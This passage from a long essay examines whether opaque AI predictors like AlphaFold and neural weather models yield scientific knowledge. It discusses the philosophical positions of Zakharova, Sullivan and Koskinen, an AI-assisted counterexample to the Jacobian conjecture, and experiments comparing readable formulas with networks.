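- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that procedure.
- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data.

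Many users of AMBER, the molecular energy model that Hinsen re-implemented, lacked structural transparency. They could read about the general method in an article, but only the code showed that the energy depended on the order of the atoms. With AlphaFold 2, people lack functional transparency instead. DeepMind has published the code, and an engineer can record every step of a run. The engineers who built the program know its overall design and how they trained it, but nobody can state the rule by which the trained network gets from a protein's sequence to its shape.

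### The AlphaFold trilemma

The philosopher Daria Zakharova (2025), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, describes three claims that each sound plausible but can't all be true:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. A prediction that nobody has tested isn't scientific knowledge unless it follows from theories, laws or mechanisms that are scientific knowledge themselves.
3. Scientific knowledge can't be strongly opaque, which would mean that no human knows it or has any way to get at it.

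Scientists treat AlphaFold's structures as knowledge, which supports the first claim. By 2020, laboratories had determined about 170,000 protein structures, mostly by slow and expensive experiments. AlphaFold has since predicted more than 200 million. Drug researchers feed these predicted structures into programs that propose molecules, then test the most promising molecules in the laboratory, but they seldom check the structures themselves.

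Zakharova supports the second claim with Halley's comet. Astronomers know that it will return in 2061 because they know the laws that govern its motion. She contrasts them with an imaginary "science guru" who has often predicted Nobel Prize-winning discoveries. Nobody would treat the guru's next prediction as a discovery. A good record isn't enough, she argues, just as someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets knows the odds but doesn't know that the ticket will lose.

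For the third claim, she imagines a black box that falls out of the sky. It would be absurd to count the information inside as scientific knowledge if nobody could access it.

AlphaFold brings the three claims into conflict. If its untested predictions of protein structure are knowledge, then by the second claim they must follow from some principle that is also knowledge. No human knows such a principle, so the third claim must be false. Zakharova accepts this conclusion. She thinks that proteins probably fold according to a general principle, that AlphaFold has implicitly learned something like it, and that this principle belongs to scientific knowledge even though people may never discover it.

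### Knowledge that nobody has

To make sense of this, Zakharova turns to Alexander Bird's account of what science as a whole knows. For Bird, this doesn't depend on what any individual scientist believes at the moment. A textbook in a library can contain scientific knowledge while nobody is thinking about its contents. What matters is the function that a result has in the institution of science, and Zakharova lists three conditions:

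- The result is something that a sentence could state.
- The institution has ways to filter out false results.
- The result feeds into further research or into decisions.

AlphaFold's structures do well on all three. "This protein has this shape" is a statement. CASP, a regular competition, tests prediction programs on structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. Researchers worldwide use AlphaFold's structures.

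The hidden principle has a much weaker claim to being scientific knowledge. Nobody has stated it, and Zakharova says only that it could arguably take the form of statements, if it exists. The tests check structures, not the principle, so AlphaFold might use shortcuts that give the right shapes without matching how proteins fold. She acknowledges this possibility but leaves it for another investigation.

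Researchers disagree about how likely such shortcuts are. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, consider a common argument for scientific realism, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. They argue that if this reasoning is sound, it also suggests that programs such as AlphaFold 2 accurately represent important aspects of the world. The statistician Tyler McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that in the kind of data where machine learning does best, many incompatible mechanisms fit the same observations, so successful prediction is weak evidence that a model has found the real one. The planetary network of Vafa and colleagues fits McCormick's argument, because it predicted positions almost perfectly but yielded no single force law.

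The third condition is also doubtful, because researchers use the structures but have no access to the principle. Zakharova replies that this distinction is slight, since the principle influences researchers' decisions through the structures. But whatever guides pigeons home made it possible for people to send messages by pigeon for centuries, and it would be odd to say that science therefore already knew how pigeons navigate.

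Bird calls accessibility "the principal means" by which knowledge gets its social role. Zakharova thinks accessibility matters this much only because humans have done most of the work so far, and she describes her own version of the account as more radical. Without that extra step, Bird's account supports well the claim that results can be knowledge when their source is unreadable, but gives little support to the claim that the source is knowledge too. His third condition resembles the demand for communicability, since people can hardly use a general principle in further reasoning until someone has stated it.

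Another way out of the trilemma is to reject the second claim. Zakharova considers a weaker version, on which an untested prediction may also be knowledge if it comes from enough data through methods that filter out falsehoods. She objects that this only repeats that AlphaFold is reliable, and leaves science with knowledge from a source that isn't knowledge. That may be less strange than she suggests. The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that scientists can justifiably rely on an opaque simulation if they have tested its results, checked that small changes don't alter them much, and compared them with what experts know. The lottery is also a poor comparison, because a ticket holder has the same evidence about every ticket, including the winning one, whereas AlphaFold's answer depends on the particular protein and comes with a confidence score for each part.

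Tech Policy Press's *The Silicon Illusion* objects that scientists could never check more than a small part of AlphaFold's 200 million predicted structures, since checking a single protein can take years. Testing a sample is enough if the untested proteins resemble the tested ones, but it is less reliable for unusual proteins. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues call AlphaFold's predictions "valuable hypotheses" that don't replace experiments. Some predicted structures may therefore be knowledge while others are only good guesses, even though they come from the same program.

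### A readable answer from an unreadable process

A predicted protein structure lists the positions of atoms. Any biologist can display it, and a chemist can check whether two atoms overlap or a bond is too long. Another laboratory can determine the structure by experiment and report that the prediction was wrong. The predicted structure itself therefore meets the demand that other researchers be able to use and criticise a result.

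But 200 million protein structures are not a law. Like the old table of Venus's positions, they record many particular facts but not how one quantity depends on another. Someone who asks why a mutation changes a protein's shape can only compare the two shapes. Kramer and colleagues can therefore accept the structures as scientific results and still deny that anyone has discovered the law of protein folding.

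Scientists also can't criticise how AlphaFold arrived at a structure as they could criticise a colleague's reasoning. Koskinen agrees with the philosopher Eamon Duede that this opacity is no problem when AI only suggests a hypothesis and scientists justify it separately. It becomes a problem when the program's output is the only evidence.

### Sullivan's case against blaming opacity

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that scientists can use an opaque model to understand the world. She argues that the usual obstacle is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

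Her first example is a model of segregation by the economist Thomas Schelling. Two kinds of coin on a chequerboard stand for two groups of people. A coin moves to an empty square if more than 70 per cent of its neighbours are of the other kind, so a coin with eight neighbours stays put if at least three are like itself. After enough moves the board is segregated, although none of the coins needed a majority of its own kind. People can see how mild preferences could produce segregation without following each coin or knowing whether a computer or a person moved them. Evidence on whether such preferences did so in a real city came only years later, from studies of where people wanted to live, and it was limited.

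Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. One learned to identify melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so link uncertainty is low, and she thinks the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. The training photographs showed mainly white skin, so this applies only to some patients.

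Another network, Deep Patient, used the medical records of about 700,000 people to predict 78 diseases. It outperformed earlier methods overall but did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that doctors test for diabetes so routinely that being tested reveals little about whether a patient will develop it. This suggests that the network partly tracked doctors' decisions rather than the causes of disease, so link uncertainty is higher.

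The third network used photographs from dating sites. Given five pictures each of a gay man and a straight man, it told them apart 91 per cent of the time. Its makers took this to support a theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also picked up grooming and the style of the photographs, which have nothing to do with these hormones. Sullivan concludes that the network explains nothing about the origins of sexual orientation. Since the networks are equally opaque, she says, opacity can't account for the difference between them.

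She is right that being able to read a model isn't enough. Bode's formula for the distances of the planets was easy to read, but nothing connected it to a law of nature. However, the comparison doesn't show that being able to read a model is unnecessary, because two factors can both matter even if only one of them varies among three examples.

### Does understanding need more than a link?

Räz and the philosopher Claus Beisbart accept Sullivan's conclusion for weaker kinds of understanding but reject it for explanatory understanding, which requires something close to a correct explanation of why a phenomenon occurs. Researchers can use a network to find that certain things go together or to get ideas about where to look next, and they can learn a lot about a subject this way without being able to explain it.

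Sullivan compares neural networks to a program that calculates factorials, such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, which a scientist can use without knowing how the code works. Räz and Beisbart object that the scientist does know what a factorial is. Nobody has a similar rule for a network that recognises handwritten digits. There are about 10²³⁶ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, and people know the right answer only for those that someone has labelled. In Creel's terms, the factorial program is functionally transparent and the network isn't.

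Sullivan also relies on saliency maps, pictures that highlight the parts of an image that most affected a network's output. Räz and Beisbart answer that such a map describes the network's behaviour only near one image. Some popular methods also give similar maps after researchers scramble the network's parameters, so these methods can't reveal much about what the network has learned.

Their main argument is that people can't rule out that a network succeeds for the wrong reasons unless they know which features it uses. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that models trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. These patients had done well because doctors gave them more intensive care. Sending such patients home because of the models' predictions would have put them in danger.

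Sullivan could describe this as link uncertainty, since the model's predictions reflected treatment rather than the course of the disease. Räz and Beisbart reply that researchers can't neatly separate link uncertainty from the problem of understanding the model, because finding out which features a model uses clarifies both the model and its link to the world. This seems right, and it leaves Sullivan with the narrower claim that scientists may learn enough about a link through outside experiments without reading the whole network. But someone who wants to explain pneumonia deaths still has to find out, by some method, how the model uses asthma.

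### Models like Kepler's law

In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan views neural networks as highly idealised toy models. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks this is the wrong comparison. Schelling invented the coins and rules of his toy model, and only later could anyone ask whether real people behaved like them, whereas a network starts from data about its subject. Jensen argues that scientists are uncertain about the causal mechanism behind the relationships the network has found, and she calls this mechanism uncertainty. She proposes treating networks as phenomenological models, which describe observed regularities without explaining them.

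Deep patient's predictions rest on real relationships in hundreds of thousands of records, so the model has some link to its subject. But a doctor can't tell whether a relationship comes from the disease, its treatment, or the habits of other doctors.

In *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024) also compare networks with phenomenological models, and argue that people mostly build networks without using the theory of the subject. AlphaFold only partly fits this description, because its design includes some biology.

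Kepler's third law was a phenomenological model until Newton explained it. If Jensen is right, critics can't exclude a network from science merely because nobody knows the mechanism behind its predictions, since they would also have to exclude Kepler's law of 1619. Kepler's law still differs from a network in that astronomers could read it, which gave Newton something to derive. A network may contain an equally important regularity, but theorists can't derive it until somebody finds it and writes it down.

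### Who answers for the result?

Koskinen raises a problem that would remain even if an opaque model were extremely accurate. Scientists depend on colleagues whose work they can't check, and many philosophers hold that this requires trust, not just reliance. A person can rely on a rope and be disappointed if it breaks, but trusting a colleague also means expecting honesty and care, and holding the colleague responsible if either is missing.

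On this view, scientists may use an instrument they don't understand if somebody else understands it and takes responsibility for it. The user of a microscope trusts the people who made it. Nobody can take that responsibility for an essentially opaque AI program, because even its developers don't fully understand it. Koskinen gives the example of a small, colourful sticker that Tom Brown and colleagues designed in 2018. Image classifiers labelled almost any scene that contained it as a toaster. People would notice that mistake, but they might miss a subtler one in a scientific image, and nobody could have vouched in advance that the classifier wouldn't make one.

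One response is to treat a scientist and a program as a single agent, with the scientist answering for both, just as people rely on their own memories without knowing how memory works. Koskinen replies that scientists must justify a claim with public reasons that others can examine, however the idea arose, and that what happens in someone's head doesn't count as a justification. If a claim rests only on an opaque program's output, there may be no such reasons.

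Ortmann thinks that established reliability is enough, and in *Of opaque oracles* (2025) offers AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample. People can certainly answer for much of AlphaFold 2. The developers can answer for the training data, the organisers of CASP for the tests, and a biologist for the decision to use a particular structure. Older instruments may not have met Koskinen's standard either, since hardly anyone seems to have known about the order of atoms in AMBER.

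Koskinen concludes only that philosophers have no satisfactory account of how trust works in science that uses AI. She doesn't claim that its results fail to be knowledge. Her argument still gives defenders of readable models a reason that doesn't depend on explanation. A person can take responsibility for the content of a law they can read, but only for how they tested a network they use.

### Can explanations come afterwards?

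Researchers who can't read a network might still learn from simplified explanations they produce after training it. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Nick Oh, 2024) argues for this practice by comparing it with human expertise. Experts often make good decisions but explain them inaccurately. Studies in 2008 found that where experts looked often didn't match the reasoning they reported. People still trust experts with a good record, so Oh thinks they shouldn't require more of a network.

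Oh thinks such an explanation can be true within stated limits, as many idealised scientific models are, even if it doesn't describe everything inside the network. But producing an explanation isn't enough to make it knowledge. Suppose a network predicts heart disease, and an explanation suggests that the network depends heavily on a certain protein in the blood. Biologists can compare this with what they know about the protein, run an experiment, and use the result to choose a better way of examining the network. In his view, understanding comes from this cycle.

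He concedes that many popular methods have done no better than random guessing at identifying which inputs matter. Methods designed for one specific task have done better. He defends only methods that demonstrably capture something about the model, which leaves researchers to find out which ones do.

Koskinen's point about public reasons also weakens the comparison with experts. When a chess player explains a move, others can judge the explanation as an argument about chess, even if it is a poor record of the player's actual thinking. An explanation of a network can be useful in the same way, but then its value comes from the experiments that support it. In the heart disease example, scientists would have a readable claim about a protein, and they could accept it even if they found that the network had never used that protein.

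### Verified but not yet understood

Heidari and Mohseni, who hold that science aims at shared human understanding, propose a way to record results that nobody can explain. They call a finding verified when people have checked it by methods their field accepts, such as repeating an experiment or having a computer check a proof, and understood when members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it.

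Heidari and Mohseni suggest four rules for handling AI results that people may not understand. A paper that reports a result from AI should say whether any human can explain why it holds. Later arguments that depend on the result should say so too, so that people who build on them know whether it has been explained. Funders should pay people to explain verified results, and universities should give them credit for it. This work should start with results that many others depend on or whose failure would cause serious harm. In an emergency, society could let AI do the research without waiting for anyone to understand it, but only after an open and democratic decision.

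Their medical examples, general anaesthesia and lithium, make the proposal look familiar. Doctors can know that a treatment works before anyone can explain how.

However, any doctor can read the sentence "lithium prevents episodes of mania in many people with bipolar disorder" and say which patients it covers and what result would count against it. Doctors don't know the mechanism. A neural network may lack both a known mechanism and readable content, and the label "verified but not yet understood" doesn't distinguish these cases.

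People can verify only what they can state. A test of Vafa and colleagues' network verifies the statement that it predicts planetary positions very accurately on certain simulated systems. Scientists can read that statement, dispute it or repeat the test, but it doesn't cover which forces act on the planets. So an opaque model can enter the scientific record through readable claims about its performance and readable results that it produces. Those claims don't yet include any general law the model may contain.

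### From a checked counterexample to an understood one

In October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results produced by AI, many with proofs that a computer can check. Heidari and Mohseni count such results as verified but not understood until mathematicians can explain their main ideas, criticise them and extend their methods without the machine.

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about polynomial maps. These take a list of numbers and return a list of the same length by adding, subtracting and multiplying them. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume near a point. If the determinant isn't zero there, nearby points go to different places, so the map can be undone locally. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo the whole map.

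On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced that this was false. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, he had used the AI model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample. It turns x, y and z into

a = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),

b = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

c = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

*On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) points out that the map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but that the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). The map can't be undone there, because the result could have come from any of the three points. Anyone who can multiply fractions can check them. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated 20 July, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz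 (2026) used a computer to check the counterexample.

At this stage the result was verified and readable, but the formulas gave little hint of why they worked. The mathematician Terence Tao took up that question on 21 July in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. He noted that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line whose complement is affine space* (2026) credits a geometric explanation to a comment that Andy Jiang had posted the day before, also with help from AI.

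The main idea can be put in school algebra. Let t = x/(1 + xy), leaving aside points where 1 + xy is zero. Substituting the three formulas shows that

2at³ − bt² + 2t − c = 0.

Someone who knows a, b and c can solve this cubic equation for t, and each solution that isn't repeated leads back to one starting point. For (−1/4, 0, 0), the equation is −t³/2 + 2t = 0, and its solutions 0, −2 and 2 give the three points above, in that order.

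The equation explains why the map can be undone locally but not as a whole. Every starting point corresponds to an unrepeated solution, which moves only slightly when a, b and c change slightly. Nearby results therefore lead back to nearby starting points. But a cubic equation usually has three solutions, so most results have three possible starting points. More surprisingly, ordinary triples x, y and z can describe every choice of an equation and one of its unrepeated solutions, and this took mathematicians more work to explain.

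Mathematicians soon put the explanation to use. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, reports that A. Gallagher had an infinite family of counterexamples by 20 July, and that on 23 July David Speyer explained the geometry using the tangent lines of a curve. Gao then built counterexamples with any number of variables above two, including maps in which a typical result has twelve starting points. Claude Fable 5 helped with the proofs. In September, van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, gave a simpler way to find such a map. The conjecture remains open for two variables.

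By Heidari and Mohseni's standard, the counterexample is now understood, since people can explain it and use the idea behind it to build new counterexamples. AI helped explain the counterexample as well as find it, so relying on AI doesn't have to leave people with results they can't follow. But this result was unusually easy to understand. It fitted on three lines, which mathematicians could rearrange and vary without the program that had found them. A biologist who wants to do the same with AlphaFold first has to extract a statement about protein folding from it.

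## What do experiments show that a readable law adds to an accurate predictor?

Extracting a law of protein folding from AlphaFold would not change the program's predictions. On the practical reading of the interpretability requirement, the law would still be worth having because it should hold for proteins unlike those in the training data, make mistakes easier to find, and fit with the rest of chemistry, and because people could learn it. Researchers can test such claims by comparing readable models with unreadable ones.

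These tests can't settle the constitutive reading, which doesn't depend on which model predicts better.

The best-known experiments in favour of readable laws are about gravity and date from before 2025.

### The densest clumps of dark matter

In simulations of the universe, dark matter gathers into clumps called halos, whose gravity pulls in the ordinary matter that forms galaxies. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) wanted to use nearby halos to predict the density of matter around a given halo. They expressed density as δ, which is 0 at the average density and 1 at twice the average.

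They trained a graph network, a neural network that calculates an influence for each pair of neighbouring objects and then adds up the influences on each object. The training discouraged the network from using many numbers to describe an influence, and in the end only one seemed to carry information. This made the problem small enough for symbolic regression, which found formulas for the influence and for what the network did with the total:

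δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ/(C₂ + C₃Mᵢ), where eᵢ = Σ (C₄ + Mⱼ)/(C₅ + (C₆rᵢⱼ)^C₇).

Mᵢ is the halo's own mass, Mⱼ is a neighbour's mass, rᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and the seven Cs are fitted constants. The formula was new to cosmologists. Its average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a simpler formula that scientists had designed by hand.

To test extrapolation, Cranmer and colleagues removed every halo with δ above 1, a fifth of the total, and repeated the whole procedure. Symbolic regression returned a formula of the same form. They then tried both models on the dense halos that neither had seen:

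| Model | Error on the training halos | Error on the unseen dense halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The network was more accurate than the formula on familiar halos, but on dense ones its error more than doubled, while the formula's rose by only a tenth. Choosing between them by their training scores would have meant picking the less accurate one for dense halos.

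The first column gives errors on the halos used to train the models, which weakens the comparison. A large network can partly memorise its training data, so some of its later decline in accuracy may be due to ordinary overfitting rather than density. The result also comes from one simulation and one way of dividing the halos.

The formula isn't fully understood either. Cranmer and colleagues could explain why near neighbours count for more than distant ones, but they left other features for later study. So the formula extrapolated well without anyone knowing the mechanism.

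### Weighing the planets

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied the same method to the solar system. They took the positions of 31 bodies (the sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013, trained a graph network on the first 30 years and tested it on the last three. They did not give the network the masses, but included one adjustable number for each body, which training could change along with the network's other parameters.

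The network predicted the bodies' accelerations with an error of about 0.2 per cent. These small errors built up because each predicted position was the starting point for the next, and after several months the predicted orbits began to drift from the real ones. Symbolic regression then tried more than a hundred million formulas for the force between two bodies, and Newton's law of gravity had the best balance of accuracy and simplicity. Orbits calculated from this formula stayed closer to the real ones than the network's did, although the formula came from the network.

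Once they had the formula, Lemos and colleagues could replace the part of the network that calculated forces with Newton's law and estimate the masses of the bodies again. The average error fell from 9.1 to 1.6 per cent. The resulting orbits were about as accurate as those calculated from Newton's law with the correct masses.

Basic physics explained the remaining errors. A planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so astronomers can find the mass only from the planet's pull on other bodies. Mercury and Venus have no moons to pull on, and their masses were among the hardest to estimate. By combining a readable law with other knowledge, its users can tell which of their results to distrust.

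But much of the answer was built into the experiment. Lemos and colleagues assumed Newton's second law and his third, by which two bodies pull on each other equally. They say the method wouldn't have worked without such assumptions. The positions came from NASA's HORIZONS service, which calculates them by fitting a model of gravity to observations, so the data already obeyed the law the program was meant to find. Lemos and colleagues also write that the formula can describe whole galaxies while the network can't. This is a reasonable inference, but they didn't test it.

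### An error that the score didn't show

The planetary network of Vafa and colleagues had no such assumptions built in, and its near-perfect predictions hid nonsensical force laws.

Their main test for this kind of failure, which doesn't need a formula, used 100 small data sets. For each one, the network had to learn a different simple function of the quantities that determine an orbit in Newton's theory. They trained a separate copy of the network on each data set and then checked that copy's answers for orbits outside the set. A network that had organised what it learned around Newton's quantities should give similar answers for planets in similar states. This network often gave different answers for planets in nearly the same state and similar answers for planets in very different states.

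Vafa and colleagues considered whether the error arose because the planets in their solar systems are so light that they hardly move their sun. They trained another network on pairs of bodies with masses in the same range. The forces it predicted also fitted a wrong formula, m₁/eʳ, where r is the distance between the bodies.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar failure in the board game Othello, where a network can learn to continue a game from a list of moves without seeing the board. The networks' preferred moves were legal about 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers trained one network to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on the wrong board were frequently the same as on the real one. The network had apparently kept enough of the board to predict moves and little more. This failure matters in practice, because networks that did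 better on the test for Othello also learned new tasks about the board more easily, such as working out who had more pieces.

In all these cases, the researchers found the error by comparing a network with laws or rules people already had. This is strong evidence that having a readable law is useful, but weaker evidence that extracting a formula from a network exposes errors, because the network's forces were visibly wrong before anybody turned them into a formula.

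People don't necessarily notice a model's mistakes just because they can read it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, tested this directly by asking 3,800 people, over several experiments, to estimate the prices of New York flats with help from a model. Some could see the model's simple formula and others saw only its predictions. People who saw a short formula were better at working out what the model would predict. But people who could see inside a model were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes on unusual flats, seemingly because they had too much information to take in. The participants weren't specialists, and a physicist reading a force law may do better.

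### A short formula can also be wrong

A formula extrapolates well only if it has the right form. Neptune is 30.1 times as far from the sun as the Earth is (D) and takes 165 years to complete an orbit (P). Kepler's law, P = D × √D, gives this figure even when fitted only to the five planets from Mercury to Jupiter. The formula P = 2.13 × D, which symbolic regression might also return for those planets, gives 64 years.

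A network could forecast Neptune's period better than the short formula does, though still badly. According to Cranmer and colleagues, the learned parts of networks typically consist of many straight pieces, and outside the training data they continue in a straight line. If a network had joined up the five planets in this way, extending the last piece, from Mars to Jupiter, would give Neptune a period of 79 years.

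Real data can cause the same trouble. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, produced conflicting formulas for the proton. Readability helped there because a physicist could see which formulas behaved sensibly far from the data, but the best-fitting formula was not guaranteed to be one of them.

### Forecasting the weather without its equations

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* contrasts the early successes of AI in physics, which were equation-finding programs such as BACON, with the best-known recent ones, which are predictors such as AlphaFold and the weather model GraphCast. The article compares these predictors with the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient device that predicted eclipses without a theory of gravity.

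Physicists know the equations of atmospheric motion, and forecasters have solved them by computer for decades. Weather centres now also use neural networks that don't contain these equations, which makes weather a hard case for the view that readable laws must predict better.

The usual standard of comparison is the ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), a set of 50 physics-based forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. A common score for an ensemble is the average distance between its forecasts and the actual temperature, minus half the average distance between each pair of forecasts. Lower scores are better. For example, if the forecasts are 20, 22 and 24 °C and the actual temperature is 23 °C, the score is 1.67 − 1.33, or about 0.33. Three identical forecasts of 22 °C would score 1. The score therefore rewards an ensemble both for being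 close to the actual temperature and for showing how uncertain it is.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, used this score to evaluate forecasts of land temperatures throughout 2022. Three days ahead, Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 scored 25 per cent better than the physics ensemble, and another network, WeatherGen, scored 17 per cent better. Weather centres usually correct physics-based forecasts statistically before publishing them. A standard correction improved the physics ensemble's score by 14 per cent, which left it behind both networks.

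The readable equations still contribute indirectly to the accuracy of the networks' forecasts. The networks learn largely from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. As Wessel and colleagues note, most of them also start each forecast from a physics-based estimate of the atmosphere's current state, though the first networks that work directly from observations are beginning to appear.

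The weather results show that knowing the correct equations doesn't guarantee the best forecast. They don't show that a network beats a short formula like Kepler's, because a physics-based forecast isn't very readable either. Its basic equations fit on a page, but nobody can tell tomorrow's temperature by reading them, and the program that solves them is enormous.

### Beyond the record

Physics-based models should be better at forecasting unprecedented weather, since their equations apply above a temperature record just as they do below it, while a neural network has only past examples to learn from. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) describe a study by Zhang and colleagues from earlier that year that seemed to confirm this. Three networks, including GraphCast, underestimated how often the weather broke records and by how much, and ECMWF's main physics-based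 forecast did better.

But those networks gave only one forecast at a time, and they were trained to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a one in four chance of 42 °C and a three in four chance of 34 °C, the average is 36 °C. A perfect forecast of the average will be 6 degrees too low whenever the heatwave arrives. Someone who checks only the days that reached 42 °C will conclude that the forecaster can't predict heatwaves, and will prefer a rival who predicts 42 °C every day.

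*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored the same forecasts in several ways and found that the ranking depended on the score. The physics-based model tended to come first when only the extremes that occurred were counted, while the networks generally did better on scores that also counted false alarms. The physics-based model predicted extremes more often, so it missed fewer but raised more false alarms. One of the scores may give false alarms too much weight, since it can penalize them three times as heavily as comparable misses. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same statistical correction to every model and found that GraphCast and another network, FuXi, then gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings.

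Ensembles avoid much of this difficulty because they can give a record some probability without predicting it outright. Still, during the heatwave of 19 July 2022, every member of the physics ensemble from three and a half days earlier had forecast too low a temperature for London. Over the whole year, Wessel and colleagues found that between 39 and 45 per cent of record temperatures were above every member of the physics ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecast was. For WeatherNext 2 the figure was 9 to 17 per cent. The statistical correction reduced the physics ensemble's figure to 9 to 16 per cent, but the corrected ensemble predicted records too often.

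Wessel and colleagues defined a record as a temperature higher than any from 1979 to 2017 at the same place and time of year. WeatherNext 2's training data ran to 2021, so it might have included some of these temperatures. Van Velthoven and colleagues based their records on 1979 to 2021 instead, and compared four networks with the physics ensemble. Their score counts only the part of a forecast beyond the record, but it includes every day, so both false alarms and misses make it worse.

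Two days ahead, all four networks did 18 to 34 per cent better on heat and 34 to 41 per cent better on cold. Ten days ahead, the gains were only 2 to 10 per cent for heat and 9 to 17 per cent for cold. On wind, three networks did 16 to 19 per cent better two days ahead, but a small one called GenCast-mini did 29 per cent worse.

For heat far beyond the old records, the networks' advantage over the physics ensemble two days ahead grew to between 55 and 62 per cent. This mostly reflects the physics ensemble's false alarms rather than the networks' skill at extrapolation, since the ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. Such heat occurred only 28 times in the data, and in those cases WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18 per cent worse than the physics ensemble's.

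The results also depend on the reference data. When Van Velthoven and colleagues scored the forecasts against ECMWF's own estimates of the weather instead of ERA5, the three networks trained only on ERA5 had errors 43 to 61 per cent larger than the physics ensemble's for temperatures overall, two days ahead. WeatherNext 2, which was also trained on ECMWF's estimates, was still 31 per cent better than the ensemble. The networks mostly kept their advantage on heat well beyond the record.

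A local record isn't necessarily new to a network trained on global data, because a temperature that London has never had may be common in Madrid. The dark matter test was stricter, since it removed dense halos everywhere. In 2025, Sun and colleagues ran a similar test on an older weather network, FourCastNet. After they removed all the stronger tropical cyclones from its training data, it couldn't forecast the strongest ones accurately. When they removed the stronger cyclones from only one ocean region, the network kept some skill there, presumably because it had seen strong cyclones elsewhere.

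Newer networks with ordinary training data predict some aspects of cyclones well. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compares three AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones and finds that the two in operational use have a larger advantage over the physics ensemble near cyclones than worldwide. But *WP-MIP* (2026), a plan for comparing weather models, reports that networks predict cyclone tracks well but make the storms much too weak.

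Taken together, the weather experiments contradict the general claim that explicit laws predict better in new conditions. The dark matter and FourCastNet results still support the narrower claim that a network may fail when its training data included nothing like the new case.

### Looking for laws inside a network

If a network predicts better than the available laws, researchers may want to know what it has learned. This was fairly easy to find out for the graph networks of 2020 and 2022, because their designers had given them a separate part for the influence of one body on another, but most networks built recently have no such part.

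Liu and colleagues looked for ellipses and forces inside their general-purpose planetary networks by checking whether a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers could reproduce a known quantity. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, a network that received only a planet's last two positions scored 0.999 for force. A network that received up to 100 positions scored about 0.9 for force, but 0.998 for the measurements of the ellipse.

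The network that fitted ellipses also made better forecasts, because an error in one position matters less when there are many other positions. A network can therefore become more accurate while its internal workings become less like Newton's explanation. Liu and colleagues speculate that the network with forces would work better in unfamiliar situations, as Newton's theory does. They didn't test this, but it would be a good experiment.

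Liu and colleagues' method finds only quantities that researchers already know to look for. They say that a fully automatic version would therefore need another program to search the network's internal numbers for simple relations and write them as laws, and that this is still difficult for general-purpose networks.

Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, describe a way to make such a search easier. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. If the input is a video of a swinging pendulum, two numbers, the pendulum's angle and how fast it changes, can be enough. SINDy can then look for a short equation that relates them. Post-hoc methods can instead estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the output. In one case, researchers used these estimates to find the most important structures in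 a turbulent flow, and trained a second program to control the flow by acting on those structures.

Vinuesa and colleagues are optimistic that scientists can learn from trained networks in these ways, but they too warn that post-hoc explanations can mislead. The task is much easier for a pendulum, because people can recognise the answer, than for a less familiar system, where no one might be able to interpret the two numbers.

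### Teaching grandmasters

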